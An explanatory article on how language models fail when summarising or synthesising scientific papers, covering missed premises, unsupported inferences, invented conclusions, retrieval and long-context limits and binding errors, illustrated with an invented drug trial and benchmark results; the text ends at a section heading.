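# How language models go wrong when they synthesise long scientific texts

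## What synthesis asks of a model, and three ways it fails

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to write prose, answer questions and summarise documents. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people now give them scientific papers. OpenAI's help page *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists summarising a research paper among the uses of an attached file. Other users ask what a whole body of research has found.

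Synthesis means stating what one long source, or several sources together, show. Extraction, which pulls out single facts, is simpler. One sentence of a paper can answer "How many people took part in the trial?", but usually no single sentence can answer "Does the drug work?" That answer depends on who took part, what the researchers measured and how they treated the people who dropped out, and a paper tends to scatter these details over its abstract, methods, tables and footnotes. Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025), in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking*, stress that a paper's text, tables and figures depend on one another, yet most programs for checking scientific claims have used only abstracts.

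### How a paper reaches the model

Before a model can process a paper, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, Anthropic's model family, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. When the paper is a PDF, the software also turns each page into an image, so the model receives the charts along with the text. Anthropic's *PDF support* puts the text alone at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page. A twenty-page paper has 30,000 to 60,000 tokens, not counting the images.

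These tokens go into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the user's request, the earlier conversation, the papers and the answer all share this space. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens would hold the text of roughly 16 to 33 twenty-page papers.

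A paper can enter the context window whole, but many products load only part of what a user uploads. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in the stored documents that match the question and places only those passages in the window. Claude's Projects, which are collections of files that a user can return to, work this way.

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies, combines the two methods. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a limit of 110,000 tokens, with a warning that the details may change. Below the limit, the full text of every document goes into the window. Above it, the software divides half of the 110,000 tokens evenly among the documents and the other half according to how much of each document remains. Ten papers of 30,000 tokens would get 11,000 tokens each, a little over a third of their length. The rest of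 a paper reaches the model only if a search finds the right passage.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given all the text in the window, including the answer so far. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After the words "the drug lowered systolic blood", nearly all the probability falls on "pressure". After "lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg", good continuations include a full stop, "at 12 weeks" and "among those who completed treatment". All of them are good English, but the choice between them determines whether the sentence represents the paper accurately.

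Training sets these probabilities, and it does not automatically favour the continuation most faithful to the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, made this point about earlier systems, which were trained to imitate human-written summaries. Such a system can score well at matching the wording of those summaries without learning to stay faithful to the document. Current models go through further kinds of training, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to return to the source. But the reasoning is generated token by token, like the answer, and can leave out the same things.

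### Supplied papers and research agents

In the simplest case, the user attaches one PDF and asks what it shows. The user chose the source and has a copy, so anyone who doubts the answer knows which document to check.

A research agent is a model that starts earlier in the process, searching for and opening documents by itself before it writes a cited report. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe the steps that most of these systems now share. The agent plans its searches, retrieves and reads sources, updates what it has gathered, and repeats the cycle until it can write the report. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), an earlier survey, also includes adaptive planning and repeated tool use in its definition. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users of ChatGPT's version describe the result they want, can edit a proposed plan, and can interrupt the work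 to change its focus. They receive a structured report with citations or links.

An agent has to make choices that never arise when a model is given a single PDF. *OpenSaC* (2026) gives the example of comparing labour markets across American states. The agent must find data series on unemployment, employment and earnings, check the definitions used in each, and match the places and months. It must also decide when it has enough evidence to answer. A mistake in any of these choices can make the conclusion wrong even if the agent reports each source correctly.

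Some agents also divide the reading. In Anthropic's account of its own research agent, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in June 2025, a lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents. These search in parallel, each with its own context window, and condense what they find for the lead agent. The model that writes the final report may therefore be working from notes on the papers, and if a subagent left a condition out of its notes, the lead agent can't include it.

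### A made-up trial

In an invented trial, researchers recruit 180 adults over 65, exclude anyone with kidney disease, and randomly assign the participants to a new drug or a placebo. Of these, 140 complete the treatment and 40 drop out. Among the completers, systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) is 4 mmHg lower at 12 weeks in the drug group than in the placebo group, but among all 180 participants there is no difference between the groups.

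The second result deserves more weight because of randomisation. Chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the two groups should be alike at the start, and a later difference between them suggests that the drug had an effect. But dropping out is not random. Suppose people whose blood pressure stayed high on the drug stopped taking it. The completers in the drug group would then have lower pressure than the completers in the placebo group even if the drug did nothing.

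Suppose a model's summary of the trial includes the sentence "In adults over 65, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg at 12 weeks." This sentence is a claim, a statement in the model's output that a reader can check against the sources. It contains several atomic facts, the smallest pieces that a reader can check separately: the participants were over 65, systolic pressure was lower with the drug, the difference was 4 mmHg, and the measurement came at 12 weeks. Many automatic checkers split claims this way. Each of these facts has a match somewhere in the paper.

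A premise is anything a conclusion depends on, such as a population, a definition, an assumption or a choice made in the analysis. The 4 mmHg result depends on at least five premises.

| Premise of the 4 mmHg result | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The participants were over 65 | The result covers younger adults |
| Nobody had kidney disease | The result covers patients whom the trial never tested |
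| The outcome was systolic blood pressure | The drug prevents strokes or heart attacks |
| The measurement came at 12 weeks | The effect lasts for years |
| The analysis covered only the 140 completers | The drug works for people who start taking it |

A sound synthesis could still fit every premise in the table into one sentence: "In 180 adults over 65 without kidney disease, the drug made no difference to systolic blood pressure at 12 weeks, although pressure was 4 mmHg lower with the drug among the 140 who completed treatment."

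### Faithfulness and factuality

Such a sentence can be judged on its faithfulness or its factuality. An output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied sources, whether or not they are true, and factual if it agrees with the world. For a research agent, the supplied sources are the documents it opened.

An answer can meet either of the two standards without meeting the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document dates the founding of Google to 2001, and a model asked about it answers 1998. That answer is true but unfaithful, whereas 2001 would have been faithful but false. Suppose the real difference among completers in the blood-pressure trial was 0.4 mmHg, but a misplaced decimal point turned it into 4 in the published paper. A summary that repeats the 4 is faithful but false. If the summary adds that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, which the paper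 never mentions, the addition is true but unfaithful.

Researchers disagree about whether adding correct information that is not in the source does any harm. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they improve the summary. In one of their examples, a system's summary of an article about a London mayoral election correctly gives the year as 2016, which the article does not mention. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, also see these additions as useful background. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021), which covers summaries of hospital records, takes the stricter view that faithfulness matters far more in medicine, because an unsupported statement makes the summary less transparent even when it is correct. The stricter view suits scientific synthesis better. Someone who asks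 what a trial showed needs to know which statements rest on the trial, and could mistake a true statement from elsewhere for a finding if it appears among the findings.

The word "hallucination", commonly used for these errors, does not distinguish between the two standards. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it to machine translation research, where it described translations unrelated to the source text. Later writers extended it to false statements about the world. Maynez and colleagues use the subcategory "extrinsic hallucination" for material that a summary adds from outside the document, whereas *HalluLens* (2025) uses it for output that conflicts with a model's training data. It is more useful to ask what went wrong between the source and the conclusion than to rely on the label.

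### Three failures

The first possibility is a missed premise. The conclusion depends on a condition in the source that the model never received, did not use or did not attach to the conclusion. In the made-up trial, the summary reports a drop of 4 mmHg in adults over 65 and omits "among completers". The model may have received only the passages that a search returned, or it may have had the whole paper and mentioned the 40 dropouts in one paragraph and the 4 mmHg in another without connecting them. Either way, the reader believes that the drug works, although the comparison of everyone who entered the trial found no difference.

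Some definitions of a bad summary don't cover this error. Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as a stretch of the summary that the document does not support, which excludes missing phrases. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* treats any sentence copied from the source as faithful by definition. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) disputes this because a summary can mislead through biased selection even if every sentence follows from the source. For example, a model could copy the trial's sentence about the completers word for word, condition included, and leave out the next sentence, about all 180. The summary would be accurate word for word but would still misrepresent the trial. A text that is supposed to state what a source shows as a whole should be judged by the broader sense of faithfulness, which covers misleading selection as well as unsupported statements.

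An unsupported inference generalises real findings, states them more firmly or combines them further than they warrant. Here the summary says that doctors should offer the drug to older patients. That advice follows from the trial only if the drug helps the people who start it as well as those who finish, the effect lasts beyond 12 weeks, a drop of 4 mmHg is worth having, and the side effects are tolerable. The trial's own result counts against the first condition, and the trial as described gives no evidence for the others. Some graders already count such inferences as errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to pass a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it.

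An invented conclusion is a finding, number or direction of effect that appears in the summary but in none of the supplied sources. For example, the summary might say that the drug cut strokes by 20%, although the trial did not count strokes. As a claim about this trial, that figure would be invented even if another study had found the same reduction. A statement that the drug raised blood pressure would also be an invented conclusion, because the trial found that the drug lowered it.

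These failures overlap, and a missed premise often causes an unsupported inference. A recommendation to prescribe the drug looks unreasonable next to the result for all 180 people. But if a summary omits "among completers", the trial looks like a positive one in older people, and a careful writer who had only that summary might recommend the drug. The difference between an inference and an invention can also be small. "Lower blood pressure may mean fewer strokes" is a cautious inference from the finding, "the drug reduces strokes" presents that inference as a result, and "the drug reduces strokes by 20%" adds an invented number.

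Some sentences fail in two ways at once. "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" leaves out the condition about completers, so it also claims too much. In such cases it helps to find the earliest point at which the summary departed from the paper, because the correction has to go there. For example, telling the model to avoid medical advice would remove the recommendation from the summary of the made-up trial, but the summary would still report a 4 mmHg benefit without saying that it appeared only among completers.

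## Text that never reaches the model or is lost in a long input

The text a model receives may not show that a trial's 4 mmHg result applies only to participants who completed the trial. If the paper is behind a paywall, a search tool may find only the abstract, which might give the result but omit the 40 dropouts. If the dropouts appear only in a flow chart, the software that converts the PDF may lose them. Even if the model receives the whole paper, it may not use a single sentence on page nine that states the condition.

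### What a search brings back

A paywall usually leaves the title and abstract free to read. A search results page shows even less, often only a snippet a sentence or two long. Research agents rarely open the pages they cite, so they may have seen only the snippet for many of their citations.

Text goes missing even when a paper is free. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, typed queries into the public web versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people checked every answer. They used only papers that anyone could open, and set four tasks:

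- return the reference details of three, five or ten papers, given their titles
- copy five items from one paper: the last sentence of the introduction, the number of figures, the number of tables, a figure caption and a table caption
- find every paper on a topic from a given month
- decide whether each of three, five or ten linked papers supports a claim about it

On the copying task, GPT-5 failed for 73% of the 140 papers and Gemini for 91%. A paper counted as a failure if at least one of five items was wrong, and the wrong item was usually the last sentence of the introduction. The products instead returned text from the abstract, which search snippets often contain. Some captions came from other web pages, such as a blog post that paraphrased the paper. A user who asked about a trial's methods could likewise get the abstract's version, with no sign that the model had not seen the methods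 section.

The failure rates on the other three tasks were:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference details, 3 papers | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Reference details, 5 papers | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| Reference details, 10 papers | 98% | 78% | 48% |
| All papers on a topic | 73% | 80% | 68% |
| Verdicts on 3 claims | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| Verdicts on 5 claims | 23% | 45% | 21% |
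| Verdicts on 10 claims | 63% | 72% | 54% |

Failure rates rose steeply with the number of papers, partly because one wrong verdict failed the whole query. If a model judges each claim correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n claims right with probability pⁿ. GPT-5 failed 12% of the three-claim queries, which implies a p of about 0.96. At that rate it would fail 35% of the ten-claim queries, but it failed 72%. The same calculation predicts failure rates of 48% for GPT-4o and 40% for Gemini, whose actual rates were 63% and 54%. Individual verdicts therefore did become less reliable with ten papers in the query, though by less than the table suggests. With five papers, only GPT-5 did worse than predicted.

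Most of these failures came from the products' search rather than from the models. When Wu and colleagues sent the full text of three papers to the same models through an API, the interface programmers use, the failure rates fell to between 1% and 3%. The web products tended to start with the abstract and stop there if it seemed to contain an answer. They also fetched far more sources than the user had linked, which put conflicting text into the context window. In a separate test on the copying task, GPT-5 got 88% to 92% of papers right when it worked as an agent outside the ChatGPT website, but took three to five times as long.

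All three models are more than a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products. The comparison with full text matters more, because any product that saves time by fetching less of a paper runs the same risk.

### Tables, figures and chunks

Even when the PDF is available, its tables can lose information during conversion to text. A PDF records each character's position on the page, so software has to work out which row and column each number belongs to. Suppose the made-up trial has a table with one column for completers and another for all participants. If the converter drops the column headings, the model receives a 4 and a 0 with nothing to show which group each describes.

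Page images avoid that loss, but models also misread images, and the safer format varies by model. *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same 124 expert-written questions with the papers in two forms, as page images and as extracted text with the figures and tables placed in order. Kimi-K2.5 scored 9 points higher out of 100 with page images, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna scored 7 points higher with extracted text. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with both.

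Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 62.6. The team had removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, so this is not a general accuracy rate. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the model read 0.0008 as 0.005, more than six times the correct value. In a table with planted errors, it caught two but missed a third, a wrong average. In a synthesis, a misread value like 0.005 would look like a precise figure from the paper.

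Models can also misidentify the section of a paper that a passage came from. Deng and colleagues found 24 papers that bore on one scientific claim and could get the full text of 22. When they asked GPT-4o to find the evidence in the PDFs, it sometimes placed a passage in the wrong section or in one that did not exist. The section matters because an introduction mostly reports other people's findings, while a results section reports the paper's own.

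Some software truncates a long document, keeping the text up to a limit and discarding the rest. This does the most damage to papers from journals that print the methods at the end. Other programs split the paper into chunks, have the model summarise each one, and then have it combine the summaries. In the made-up trial, the 40 dropouts might be in the first chunk and the 4 mmHg result in the third. Nothing in the first chunk shows that the main result depends on the dropouts, so the model can easily leave them out of its summary, and it cannot recover them when it combines the summaries.

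A running summary, which the model rewrites after each new chunk, can also lose details. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

Programs that retrieve passages also split the paper. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) measured the effect in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, using 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. Given a finding from the abstract, a model had to locate the matching hypothesis in the body of the paper and then the statistics that supported it. The model received either the full text, a few paragraphs picked by a search program, or the exact paragraph marked by a human expert. The scores below are averages over four models and run from 0 to 1. A high score requires finding most of the right material and adding little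 else.

| Text supplied | Hypothesis | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 5 paragraphs from a basic search | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 20 paragraphs from a basic search | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 paragraphs from the best search | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| The exact paragraph | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Models were worse at finding statistics when given five paragraphs chosen by a basic search than when given the whole paper, presumably because the search often missed the paragraph containing the statistics. With the better search, models did better on average than with the whole paper, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with the full text.

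The last row shows that retrieval is only part of the problem. Even when given only the right paragraph, the models scored about half marks on the statistics. In one health benchmark, most failures also arose after retrieval. Some of the shortfall may be because Koneru and colleagues had removed all tables and figures from the papers. The four models were also fairly small or old, so stronger ones would probably score higher.

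### Why long inputs are harder to use

The papers in that test averaged about 18,000 tokens, which fits easily into a modern context window. Yet the models were worse at finding hypotheses in the full text than in 20 paragraphs from it, so extra text can hurt performance even when it all fits.

Part of the reason lies in attention, the calculation through which a model draws on earlier text. Before writing a token, the model gives each earlier token i a score sᵢ for its relevance, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

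weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose the one token that matters scores 9.2 and 10,000 others score 0. Since exp(9.2) is about 10,000, the important token gets half the total attention weight. Among a million others it would get only 1%. Tokens from similar passages reduce its share even more. Three tokens that score 8 would together get almost as much weight as the one that scores 9.2, and a scientific paper is full of near matches, such as the same outcome at another date or in another subgroup. A real model runs many of these calculations in parallel and in layers, and training can sharpen the scores, so a long input does not have to ruin the result. But as the input grows, the gap between the right passage's scores and the rest must widen.

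A model's accuracy can also depend on where the relevant text appears in the input. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave the models of the time a set of documents and varied the position of the useful one. According to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy was highest when that document came at the beginning or end and fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. The effect became known as "lost in the middle".

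One explanation is that the middle of the input is at a disadvantage even before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this from the structure of the models. The earliest tokens can influence the output along many routes through later tokens, and the most recent token has a direct route, but the middle has neither advantage. Training made the dip relatively deeper in the model that the paper measured, but that model was tiny by current standards and its input was only 2,048 tokens long. Some larger models favour the start of the input and others the end, and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which the effect almost disappears in practical retrieval.

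Newer models have improved, but only under some conditions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school mathematics problem in up to 64,000 tokens of other text and tested nine models from Chinese developers. When the other text consisted of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right with the target problem at the end and 8% with it in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell only from 100% to 68%, and the three other new models scored within 6 points of what they had scored with the problem at the end. When the other text consisted of unsolved problems, all four new models scored 16 to 56 points lower with the target problem in the middle than at the end.

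The surrounding text matters as much as the position. Accuracy barely fell for most of the five older models when the surrounding text was unrelated news and encyclopaedia articles. With other problems around it, a problem in the middle was often confused with its neighbours, and 76% of those five models' wrong answers to it matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. This test is harsher than asking about a paper, because the question was buried in the middle, whereas users normally put it at the start or end. With 50 problems per condition, the smaller differences could also be chance. Still, a model given several similar papers could make the same kind of mistake by attributing a result to the wrong study.

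### What current models can find

The best models are now very good at finding a specific passage in a long input, and the "lost in the middle" problem has nearly disappeared for this kind of search. In a common test, a user asks for many poems and essays over a long conversation, including eight in nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce a particular one. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.3% of the time with a million tokens of input, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Anthropic's figures in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's version of the test with between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100% with half as much, as Willison reported.

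Scores fall further when the model has to connect many pieces of information. In one test, the input is a long list of links in a network, and the model must follow them outward from a starting point. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens of input and 79.4 with a million, according to figures from Anthropic's documentation reproduced on the website Agentpedia.

Tasks that require a model to rule things out are also difficult. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models word lists about 128,000 tokens long and asked them to find, among other things, five neighbouring words in alphabetical order. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but accuracy dropped when the list also contained sequences with a single pair out of order. When models were asked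 for all matching sequences instead of one, although each list still held only one, accuracy also dropped for most models, with the exception of Opus, which improved.

Word lists differ greatly from papers, but the second change resembles what synthesis requires. To report the 4 mmHg properly, a model has to find the result and check that nothing elsewhere in the paper limits it. *XL-DocBench* (2026) found a similar weakness with very long documents. The best score was 30.8% on questions that tested whether a system had covered all the relevant material, compared with 55.2% on "what if" questions and 51.1% on questions that combined values. The systems could often do the calculation once they had the evidence, but they struggled to keep track of all the evidence they needed. Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

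### Answers to questions the documents cannot answer

A longer input can also make a model more likely to state something that the input does not contain. The largest measurement of this is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which processed 172 billion tokens. Roig used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance and a program could mark the answers. Some questions asked about facts in one document, and others required several documents. A third kind asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a document did not give, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

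The study covered 35 open-weight models, which others can download and run. It tested all 35 on inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 on 128,000, and 11 on 200,000. The table shows how often some of the models fabricated an answer, each at its most favourable setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
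| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study, at 1.19%, while the typical model fabricated about a quarter of the time even with the shortest input. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than 10% of the time, but GLM 4.5 was not one of them. Several weak models instead fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, though most of them also became less accurate overall.

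A model that is good at finding facts in documents can still fabricate answers when the documents don't contain them. With the shortest input, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the unanswerable questions and GLM to 3.4%. A test with only answerable questions would give the two models about the same score.

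Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is a common recommendation for factual work. Across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60%, but a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. Roig concludes that zero can increase fabrication for most models. The count only weakly supports this, because the study compared zero with three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest fabrication rate about 75% of the time.

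There is stronger evidence that raising the temperature reduces endless repetition. At temperature zero, a model that starts repeating a phrase may never stop, because the phrase remains the most likely continuation. With 200,000 tokens of input, GLM 4.7 kept generating until it reached the length limit in 2.59% of answers at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature 1. Eight of the ten models with this problem improved with each increase in temperature.

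These rates do not apply directly to scientific synthesis. Template documents are more uniform than papers, the questions required short answers rather than summaries, and Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, tested no closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The longer inputs also contained more documents, so some of the rise in fabrication may come from the number of similar records rather than from length.

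## Premises that are read but not attached to the conclusion

A model with every relevant passage in its context window still has to join them correctly. The paper on the made-up trial might give the population in its methods section, the 4 mmHg in a table and the 40 dropouts in its discussion. To reach a correct conclusion, the model has to attach all three to the same result, a step researchers call binding.

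When binding fails, every part of a wrong sentence can be genuine. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, asked several AI systems for particular results from reports of clinical trials. One trial, SELECT2, tested a procedure that removes a clot from the brain after a large stroke. Its report gives deaths at two points in time:

| | Clot removal plus medical treatment | Medical treatment alone |
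|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) |
| Died within 90 days | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) |

OpenHands, an agent program, had to find the number of deaths within 90 days. It gave the figures for hospital deaths instead, and its final report still listed them under the 90-day heading. This understated the deaths by more than a third, but a search of the trial report for "42" and "178" would have found both numbers.

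A model can also discard a premise it has just worked out. In one of the team's test runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used a calculator program in eight cases to judge whether a body of evidence was too imprecise. The calculator was right all eight times and its results went back into the model's input, but the model replaced four of them with wrong judgements. In one case it considered only the range of plausible effects and ignored whether the studies had enough participants. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

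### Conditions, definitions and unstated assumptions

Some premises are conditions that the paper states outright, such as a time point or the group of people analysed, and models mix up even these. *meta-pipe* (2026) lists several known failures of this kind in the program of the same name, which automates reviews of research. The program takes numbers from the wrong table, mistakes another outcome for the main one, and confuses intention-to-treat populations, which include everyone assigned to a treatment, with per-protocol populations, which include only those who followed the plan. The made-up trial's results for all 180 participants and for the 140 completers differ in much the same way.

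Definitions cause trouble when they differ between papers. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examines papers on intercropping, which means growing two crops together. One paper may report the yield of each crop, another the yield of the whole field, and a third the land-equivalent ratio. To calculate this ratio, researchers divide each crop's yield in the mixture by its yield when grown alone, then add the two results. If barley reaches 70% of its yield when grown alone and peas reach 40%, the ratio is 1.1, so the mixture uses land more efficiently. But the ratio means little if the crops grown alone received more fertiliser. A model that copies "1.1" correctly must also take into account what the number measures and which plots it compares.

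Naming the fields of a form does not settle what counts as evidence for a field or how to interpret its value. According to *Adapt Semantics, Not Structure* (2026), extraction instructions rarely specify either.

Other premises appear nowhere in the paper because its authors took them for granted. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) defines such implicit assumptions as premises that "most people in the field never question". Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested what happens when a model has to supply one. Their puzzles used invented biology reports from 12 laboratories. A copying accident had reversed every result from some of the laboratories, so that increases appeared as decreases, and the model had to identify those laboratories. Two laboratories had run each experiment. If their reports disagreed, one laboratory's records must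 be reversed, and if they agreed, either both were reversed or neither was. Each puzzle also contained one misleading comparison, so the right answer was the one that fitted the most evidence.

The reports did not mention that the experiments came in pairs. When the team added a sentence saying so, without identifying the pairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 92% of the 48 puzzles, up from 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88% without the sentence and 85% with it, so it had probably already inferred the pairing.

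Claude's expectations about biology also led it away from the best answer. In these puzzles, the second-best answer matched ordinary biology better than the best one. When simply asked to interpret the evidence, Claude chose the second-best answer 71% of the time and the best one 27%. After the team changed the reported directions so that biology favoured neither answer, Claude found the best one 79% of the time, although the logic of the puzzle was the same. GPT's rate rose from 65% to 77%, which could be chance. In real research, a surprising result may deserve some doubt, but a synthesis should at least tell the reader that the evidence points to it.

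### Linking claims to evidence in full papers

Real papers require similar matching, because a claim in the conclusion may rest on an experiment many pages earlier. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, a test of this matching. Here a claim is an assertion in the paper itself, not in a model's summary. Four doctoral students chose 100 papers on artificial intelligence, most of them under 20 pages and light on mathematics. They highlighted each claim and then the passages that supported or contradicted it, but did not use the abstract or introduction as evidence.

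Six models then did the same task with three kinds of prompt:

- in a single pass, one prompt asked for all the claims, the evidence for each and an evaluation
- in three passes, separate prompts asked for the claims, then the evidence, then the evaluation
- one by one, the model listed the claims and then searched the paper again for each claim's evidence

Precision is the share of a model's answers that match the annotators' answers, and recall is the share of the annotators' answers that the model finds. The table gives each model's best results across the three kinds of prompt.

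| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Gemini-Exp_1114 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The models found between half and two-thirds of the evidence that annotators had marked, but most of the passages they offered as evidence were not among those marked. For GPT-4-Turbo, this was true of about two passages in three. Some literature tools make a related mistake when they treat a passing mention of a topic as a real discussion of it.

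Not every mismatch is an error, because people also disagree about what counts as evidence. When a second group of annotators repeated the work on 30 papers, the team measured agreement between the two groups using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It was 0.76 for claims, 0.66 for evidence and 0.62 for the links between them. The best model's F1 for evidence was 0.47. All six models are now about two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

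The models tended to link passages that were further apart than the annotators did. With a single pass, the average distance between a claim and its evidence ranged from 64 sentences for Ministral to 121 for Phi. Claude, LLaMA and Phi each made at least one link across more than 2,200 sentences, while GPT-4-Turbo's longest links covered about 700. Javaji and colleagues regard very long links as a likely source of false matches. These distances include both correct and incorrect links, so they do not show how fast accuracy falls as evidence gets further from its claim.

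### From single facts to complete results

A meta-analysis pools numerical results from several studies, so it depends on binding even more than an ordinary summary does. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields, including hotel energy use, eyesight and burnout. The queries progressed from single facts to complete results. An answer counted only if every part was right and came from the right paper. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over both models and two ways of supplying the papers.

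| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Population | 0.35 |
| All variables | 0.44 |
| Predictor and outcome, as a pair | 0.26 |
| Predictor, outcome and statistical method | 0.21 |
| Predictor, outcome, method, conditions and size of effect | 0.00 |

Tan and D'Souza conclude that the models mainly struggle to keep facts together rather than to recognise them. The table only partly supports this, since the models already did poorly at identifying populations and listing variables. One expert prepared all the reference answers, and a model may have lost marks for describing a population differently than the expert did.

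The F1 of zero in the last row is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports an average recall for the same query of 0.45 on papers with one to five results and 0.32 on papers with 31 or more. These recall figures are incompatible with an F1 of zero unless the two metrics use different scoring rules. The decline from 0.45 to 0.32 still suggests that models leave out a larger share of the results when a paper reports many similar ones.

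The wrong answers give more direct evidence of binding errors. In 15.5% of the 4,430 wrong answers about pairs of variables, the model had the right two variables but had swapped the predictor and the outcome. For example, a study that used compassion to predict burnout would be reported as one that used burnout to predict compassion. Swapping the variables doesn't change a simple correlation, but it usually changes the result of a regression. When the models read one paper at a time and also had to name the method, 21.6% of their wrong answers attached a real pair of variables to a method, effect or condition from elsewhere in the paper. This happened most often in papers that used the same variables in several analyses.

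Small errors of this kind can make a total wrong. The models correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20% of the time, although their F1 for extracting sample sizes was 0.66.

### Finding the right passage and reading it

The study of hypotheses and statistics by Koneru and colleagues helps separate errors in choosing a passage from errors in reading it. One paper it examines compares how people describe members of their own group and other groups. The correct evidence was that basic mental states made up 9.7% of descriptions of outsiders and 27.6% of descriptions of insiders. The model instead returned the figures for complex mental states, 0.5% and 3.6%. Both results come from the same experiment and point in the same direction, so the substitution would be easy to miss.

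Some errors that look like failed searches begin with the wrong hypothesis. With the best search program, the models' average score for statistics rose from 0.29 to 0.42 when they also received the correct hypothesis, which identified the result to look for. This closed more than half of the gap to the 0.52 they scored when given the exact paragraph.

### Six premises at 95% each

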